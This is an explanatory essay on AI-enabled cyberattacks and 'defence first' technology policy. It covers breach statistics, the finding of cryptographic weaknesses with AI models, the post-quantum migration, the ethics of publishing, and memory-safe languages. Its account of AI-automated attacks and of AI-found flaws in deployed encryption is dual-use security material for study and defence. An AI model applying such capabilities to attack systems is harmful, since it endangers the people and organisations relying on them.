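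The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. (Under a Trump administration order, agencies are to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) The warning lists technical signs of an attack but gives no count of victims or losses. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks (Skinner). These statements confirm that the problem is widespread but don't measure how much it has grown.

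Japan has published the sharpest increase. Its privacy regulator received about 10 reports a day in September and 52 a day in the first 16 days of October. Reports were already rising before October. Companies filed 1,264 from April to September, more than the 1,256 in the whole previous financial year. The regulator doesn't say how many attacks involved AI, but *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many probably did.

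The regulator also counted 260 million people whose data had leaked since April, about twice Japan's population. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) explains that many people were counted more than once. This inflates the total, but the figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms, which can make it too low.

### What a lasting shift would look like

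To show that attack is outpacing defence, the evidence would have to show harm growing faster than the activity exposed to it. If losses from online fraud double while online trade also doubles, each pound of trade is as safe as before. The increase would also have to last after defenders had time to respond. Ukraine's interception rate fell during 2025 and then recovered as interceptor drones arrived, so a graph that stopped in December would have looked like a lasting gain for Russia.

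A wave of attacks that mainly hits firms with old software and missing patches shows that attackers are reaching more of these firms. If losses also rose at large firms that patch quickly and monitor their networks, that would be much stronger evidence that attack had become easier relative to defence. Some evidence would not appear in the harm figures, such as rising security budgets and insurance premiums, or organisations taking services offline because they could no longer protect them.

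Changes in reporting can look like changes in harm. Suppose a country has 1,000 breaches every year. If victims report 20 per cent of them one year and 50 per cent the next, reports rise from 200 to 500 although the number of breaches is the same. Japanese companies have to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so a report in October can concern a break-in from months before. News of other breaches may also prompt companies to check their own records.

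One attack can also lead to many reports. On 13 November hackers attacked KARTE, a service that Japanese companies use to send information to customers, and the breach affected about 2,200 of those companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each had filed a report, the attack would have produced more reports than the 2,094 filed from April to mid-October. The private survey behind that article counted only 237 breach cases in all of November, including 52 at providers of online business services, which had fewer than 10 a month before the autumn. The number of attacks and the number of affected companies can therefore differ widely in the same month, though both rose in Japan.

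Other errors make harm look smaller than it is. Spies who copy files without disrupting anything may cause no insured loss, and the victim may never find out. This omission could be large. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and linked about three-quarters of them to states. Counts of AI attacks can also be too low. One of the FBI's signs of Artex, a popular attack program, is the program's name in a network's records, but an attacker can change that name. If attackers switch to tools that are harder to detect, the number of detected attacks could fall while the real number rises.

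By early December, the increase the NCSC described had lasted about three months, only slightly longer than organisations typically take to patch a flaw that attackers are using.

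## Building the defence first

Gas masks, interceptor drones and the patches for the Morris worm all came after the attacks they were meant to stop. Differential technology development is an attempt to reverse that order by speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones.

### Bostrom, Sandbrink and Buterin

Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He doubted that governments could block a powerful technology forever, but thought they could influence which technologies came first. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the weapons. In biology, he favoured speeding up work on vaccines, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

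Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues made building the defence first a principle for research funders and regulators in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). Suppose a dangerous tool is due in 2030 and the defence against it in 2034. Funders and regulators could try to delay the tool by two years and bring the defence forward by two, so that both arrived in 2032. They could speed up technologies that make the dangerous tool itself safer, such as code locks for nuclear weapons, or that protect people from its effects, such as vaccines. They could also speed up safer substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal. This requires foreseeing what a technology will do and having some control over its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

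Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, began arguing for "defensive acceleration" in November 2023. He wanted protection that doesn't depend on a central authority deciding who can be trusted, through computer security, sturdier infrastructure and defences against disease and misinformation. By January 2025 he worried that very capable AI might arrive before these defences were ready. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI and, if that wasn't enough, having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new authorisation every week from several international bodies. These bodies could authorise only all the chips or none, so that nobody could use the system to shut down just a rival's chips.

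The three proposals define "defensive" differently. Bostrom judges a technology by whether it lowers the overall risk of catastrophe, and Sandbrink and colleagues by whether it reduces the danger from another technology. Buterin also considers who controls it, so a surveillance system that caught every terrorist would fail his test if it gave one government power over everybody.

### An AI that finds flaws

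More than 100 companies warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories also described the same models as already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years, and spoke of a "defenders' window", as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports.

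Bostrom's test is hard to apply to such a model, because nobody can forecast total harm with and without it. Buterin's test gives conflicting results for a model that anyone can download, because no authority controls it but every attacker has it too. OpenAI at first limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a limit keeps those abilities from most attackers but leaves OpenAI to decide whom to trust.

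Sandbrink's emphasis on timing is more useful. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes researchers using Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. No production system was affected, so people learned of the weakness before they depended on HAWK. If a model finds a similar weakness in a method that banks already use, the banks have to replace that method before an attacker finds the weakness too.

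The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes. The world is already choosing new cryptographic methods, so it can drop the weak ones. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green adds that an attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version and see whether it recovers the key, but that subtler results still need human experts.

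An AI that finds flaws is most clearly defensive when developers use it before releasing their software. After release, its effect depends on how fast people can install a fix.

### Cheap to lock, expensive to break

Cryptography is the best example of people building a defence early. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand, perhaps by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to agree on a key in public. With tiny numbers, it works like this:

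1. Ann and Ben openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5.
2. Ann secretly picks 3, works out 5^3 = 125, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 10.
3. Ben secretly picks 7, works out 5^7 = 78,125, divides by 23 and sends Ann the remainder, 17.
4. Ann works out 17^3 and Ben works out 10^7. Both get a remainder of 14 after dividing by 23, so 14 is their shared key.

An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 10 and 17, but needs one of the secret numbers to get the key. With numbers this small, it is easy to find one by trying every possibility. When the numbers have hundreds of digits, no publicly known method can find one on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

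Most websites now use elliptic curves, a different kind of arithmetic that gives the same protection with shorter keys. For a well-chosen curve with n-bit keys, the best published general attack takes about 2^(n/2) steps, while the user's work grows roughly as n^3 at most. Doubling the key from 128 to 256 bits therefore multiplies the user's work by at most about eight and the attacker's by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. Few other technologies give the defender an advantage that grows so quickly.

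That advantage depends on nobody finding a better attack. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that mathematicians can often prove that breaking a scheme efficiently would also solve a particular mathematical problem. But they usually can't prove that the problem is hard.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to calculate, could break two common public-key methods, Diffie–Hellman and RSA, though nobody had built such a machine. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for replacements that both ordinary and quantum computers should find hard to break, and invited everyone to attack the proposals. In 2022 researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three finished standards in August 2024, before any quantum computer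 could carry out Shor's attack in practice.

There was a good reason to start early. A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once an attack exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the problem to a simple sum. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years and a working attack is z years away, some secrets will come out too early whenever

x + y > z

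Suppose medical records must stay private for 20 years, switching to new encryption takes 5 years, and an attack that breaks the current encryption is 15 years away. Records sent just before the switch is finished will become readable 10 years too soon.

### The December 2026 announcement

Most of this planning assumed that the threat would come from quantum computers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in encryption already in use while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, so they have always been there, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

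They didn't say which algorithms were affected. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had told operators of sensitive US systems to list the cryptography they use and look for certain types. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from those types that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less sure, because the agency's older guidance already preferred larger curves and long RSA keys, so it might have named the same types without any new attack. The public evidence doesn't show which interpretation is right.

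The replacement standards also came into question that week, because Anthropic had separately found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and two of the standards use them: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, concluded that the attack needs far more computation against the current standards than attacks already known. It would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits.

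The lattice result matters because it means that enlarging the standards in a certain way would increase their resistance to quantum attack much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. It doesn't apply directly to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are instead strengthened by adding more components of the same size. CIRG still expects someone to improve the attack soon. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run.

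CIRG advises organisations to keep switching to the new systems, because a quantum computer could break the old ones much more easily. It also recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had a 5 per cent chance of being broken within ten years, independently of the other, the chance of both being broken would be 0.25 per cent. But the most widely available hybrid combines ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right, that hybrid may be little safer than ML-KEM alone, though still much safer than the curve alone.

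### From a standard to a working defence

A published standard protects nobody until people install it. Adoption has been fairly quick for key agreement. By the last week of October 2025, more than half of the non-bot traffic to the internet company Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption, according to Cloudflare (2025). InfoQ (2026) reported a share of over 60 per cent in March, and GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reported 73 per cent in December.

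That is roughly 23 percentage points in 13 months. At the same pace, the remaining 27 points would take another 15 months, and the last few sites and devices are usually the slowest to change. The figures also cover only traffic reaching Cloudflare. A visitor's connection to Cloudflare can use the new encryption even when the connection from Cloudflare to the server behind it doesn't. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* measures support on those servers separately.

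Work on proving who is at the other end of a connection is further behind. A website identifies itself with a certificate, a small file that a trusted organisation has signed digitally. Connections with post-quantum keys still use the older kind of certificate. Someone who could forge one might impersonate a bank and read whatever the customer sent, even though the connection was encrypted.

Engineers had reasonably put off replacing certificates. Encrypted messages can be recorded now and decrypted later, but a forged signature is useful only during a live attack, and nobody had a quantum computer that could forge one. An attack that runs on ordinary computers removes that reason for waiting, and Valsorda now treats certificates as urgent. Certificates are also harder to replace than encryption, because a browser has to accept old ones until nearly every site has a new one. As long as the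 browser accepts them, an attacker can forge one even for a site that has already switched.

Several large organisations have brought their deadlines forward:

| Organisation | Old date for finishing | New date |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | 2035 | 2030 |
| Cloudflare | 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027 |

Otto reports that the federal change came from an executive order earlier in 2026. Cloudflare (2026) attributes its new date to AI-accelerated research, and GeekRadar reports that the company aims to be ready to issue new certificates by the end of March. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, also backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

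These companies can update their own software centrally. A military command system, as Hurst notes, may have to run for decades, and the National Security Agency's advice includes deciding what to do about equipment that nobody can patch. For such systems, having the standard two years early makes little difference unless there is also money to replace the hardware.

### When publishing helps defenders

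Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their methods secret during the switch. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge such decisions. Publication helps attackers most if they couldn't have made the discovery themselves but can use it once they have it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A top intelligence agency may be above it because it could make the discovery without help, while an ordinary thief may be below it because he couldn't use the discovery even if it were published.

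For defenders, it also matters whether they already know about the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists and what it costs to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields:

| Published knowledge | Solution | Spreading the solution |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually a patch within weeks | Easy with automatic updates |
| How to make a new virus | Sometimes none, as there is still no HIV vaccine | – |
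| How to copy a building's master key | Give up master keys | Someone has to change locks by hand |
| How to enrich uranium, in the 1960s | No adequate defence against the bomb | – |
| How to imitate a voice with AI | Stop trusting familiar voices | Millions of people have to change their habits |

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge", a 2020 paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, warns AI researchers against adopting the norms of computer security, where openness often works because flaws can be patched quickly. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice. Criminals have used this to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. Knowledge of a defence can also help attackers. The developers of Grover, an AI model that wrote fake news articles, built a detector for its output. When they used the detector to filter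 the articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, though they don't count its other benefits, such as faster science. Their software example looks optimistic now that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

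By these criteria, withholding the methods in December was sensible. A solution exists but will take years to reach everyone, and people can install a new standard without knowing the details of an attack. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to defend. Valsorda and Hurst had to guess them from the wording of an advisory, and engineers who don't know what is weak can't be sure what to replace first. Naming them would have shown attackers where to look, but a published inventory list already gives hints. The announcement also shows other laboratories that there is something to find. Anthropic cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

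### Languages that rule out a type of flaw

Memory-safe programming languages avoid much of the problem of disclosure, because they prevent even flaws that nobody has found. The program that let the Morris worm in was written in C, which leaves the programmer to check that a line of text fits into the memory reserved for it. A memory-safe language such as Rust checks this automatically. The worm's overlong line might have crashed a program written in Rust, but it couldn't have taken control of it.

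This defence is much older than the worm. In the early 1960s the computer scientist Tony Hoare and his colleagues built a system for the language Algol that checked every access to a list of values. They offered customers a faster version without the checks, but the customers refused it. A decade later, C's designers chose speed and direct control of memory, and most operating systems followed. Microsoft found in 2019 that about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory flaws.

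The best measurements come from Google's Android phone software. As Google's engineers wrote more new code in safe languages, the number of memory flaws reported each year fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. These flaws made up 76 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019, 35 per cent in 2022, 24 per cent in 2024 and less than 20 per cent in 2025. In November 2025 Google reported that about five million lines of Rust had contained one memory flaw, caught before release, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but that can't plausibly explain a difference this large.

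Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Flaws are most common in new code, because people find and fix them over time. Google estimated that five-year-old code has between a seventh and a third as many flaws per line as new code. But an AI model recently found a flaw in OpenBSD that had survived for 27 years, so some old code may look safe only because nobody has searched it thoroughly.

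Memory-safe languages such as Rust don't prevent mistakes in a program's logic, such as a function that gives access to people who shouldn't have it.

### Whom the defence protects, and from whom

Almost everyone benefits when a phone has fewer flaws, but between rival states a new defence can create a danger elsewhere. The Course Correct essay calls the belief that safety comes mainly from inventing better defences "naive defensive acceleration". It sees a "cult of the defensive" today, the opposite of the faith in attack before 1914. It argues that technologies have no fixed offence-defence balance of their own, and that peace depends more on diplomacy and political institutions than on inventions. In its example, an imaginary country walls off one neighbour, which tempts another to use a biological weapon. The country might have done better to ally with the second neighbour.

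Public-key encryption is a defence that moved danger elsewhere. It protects online banking, but it also gave criminals a better method of extortion. They can lock a victim's files with one key and keep the only key that unlocks them, as in the WannaCry ransomware attack.

The switch to new standards could affect relations between states. A country that has replaced its own encryption can exploit a weakness in everyone else's with less fear of retaliation in kind. The National Security Agency both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, and it once kept EternalBlue for its own use. There is no public evidence that it has exploited the new weaknesses, and the US government has urged everyone to switch quickly. But until other governments finish their own migration, they have to trust that the agency is not exploiting those weaknesses.

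The Course Correct considers some defensive work on AI and biology very promising, and accepts that some conflicts have an obvious defender, as when a lone terrorist tries to start a pandemic. Easy access to vaccines and treatments for everyone would make such an attack much harder, and regulating every machine that makes DNA would be difficult anyway. The paper also supports giving security staff the best AI tools for finding and patching flaws. Its doubts are mainly about conflicts between great powers, where either side might attack first. It calls for "careful defensive steering" alongside work on alliances and on institutions that can investigate and stop threats.

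This criticism applies most to missile shields and least to air filters, vaccines and safer programming languages, which do little to help their owners attack anyone. Buterin's revisions also move partway towards the criticism, since liability and a pause on computing power both need courts or governments to enforce them.
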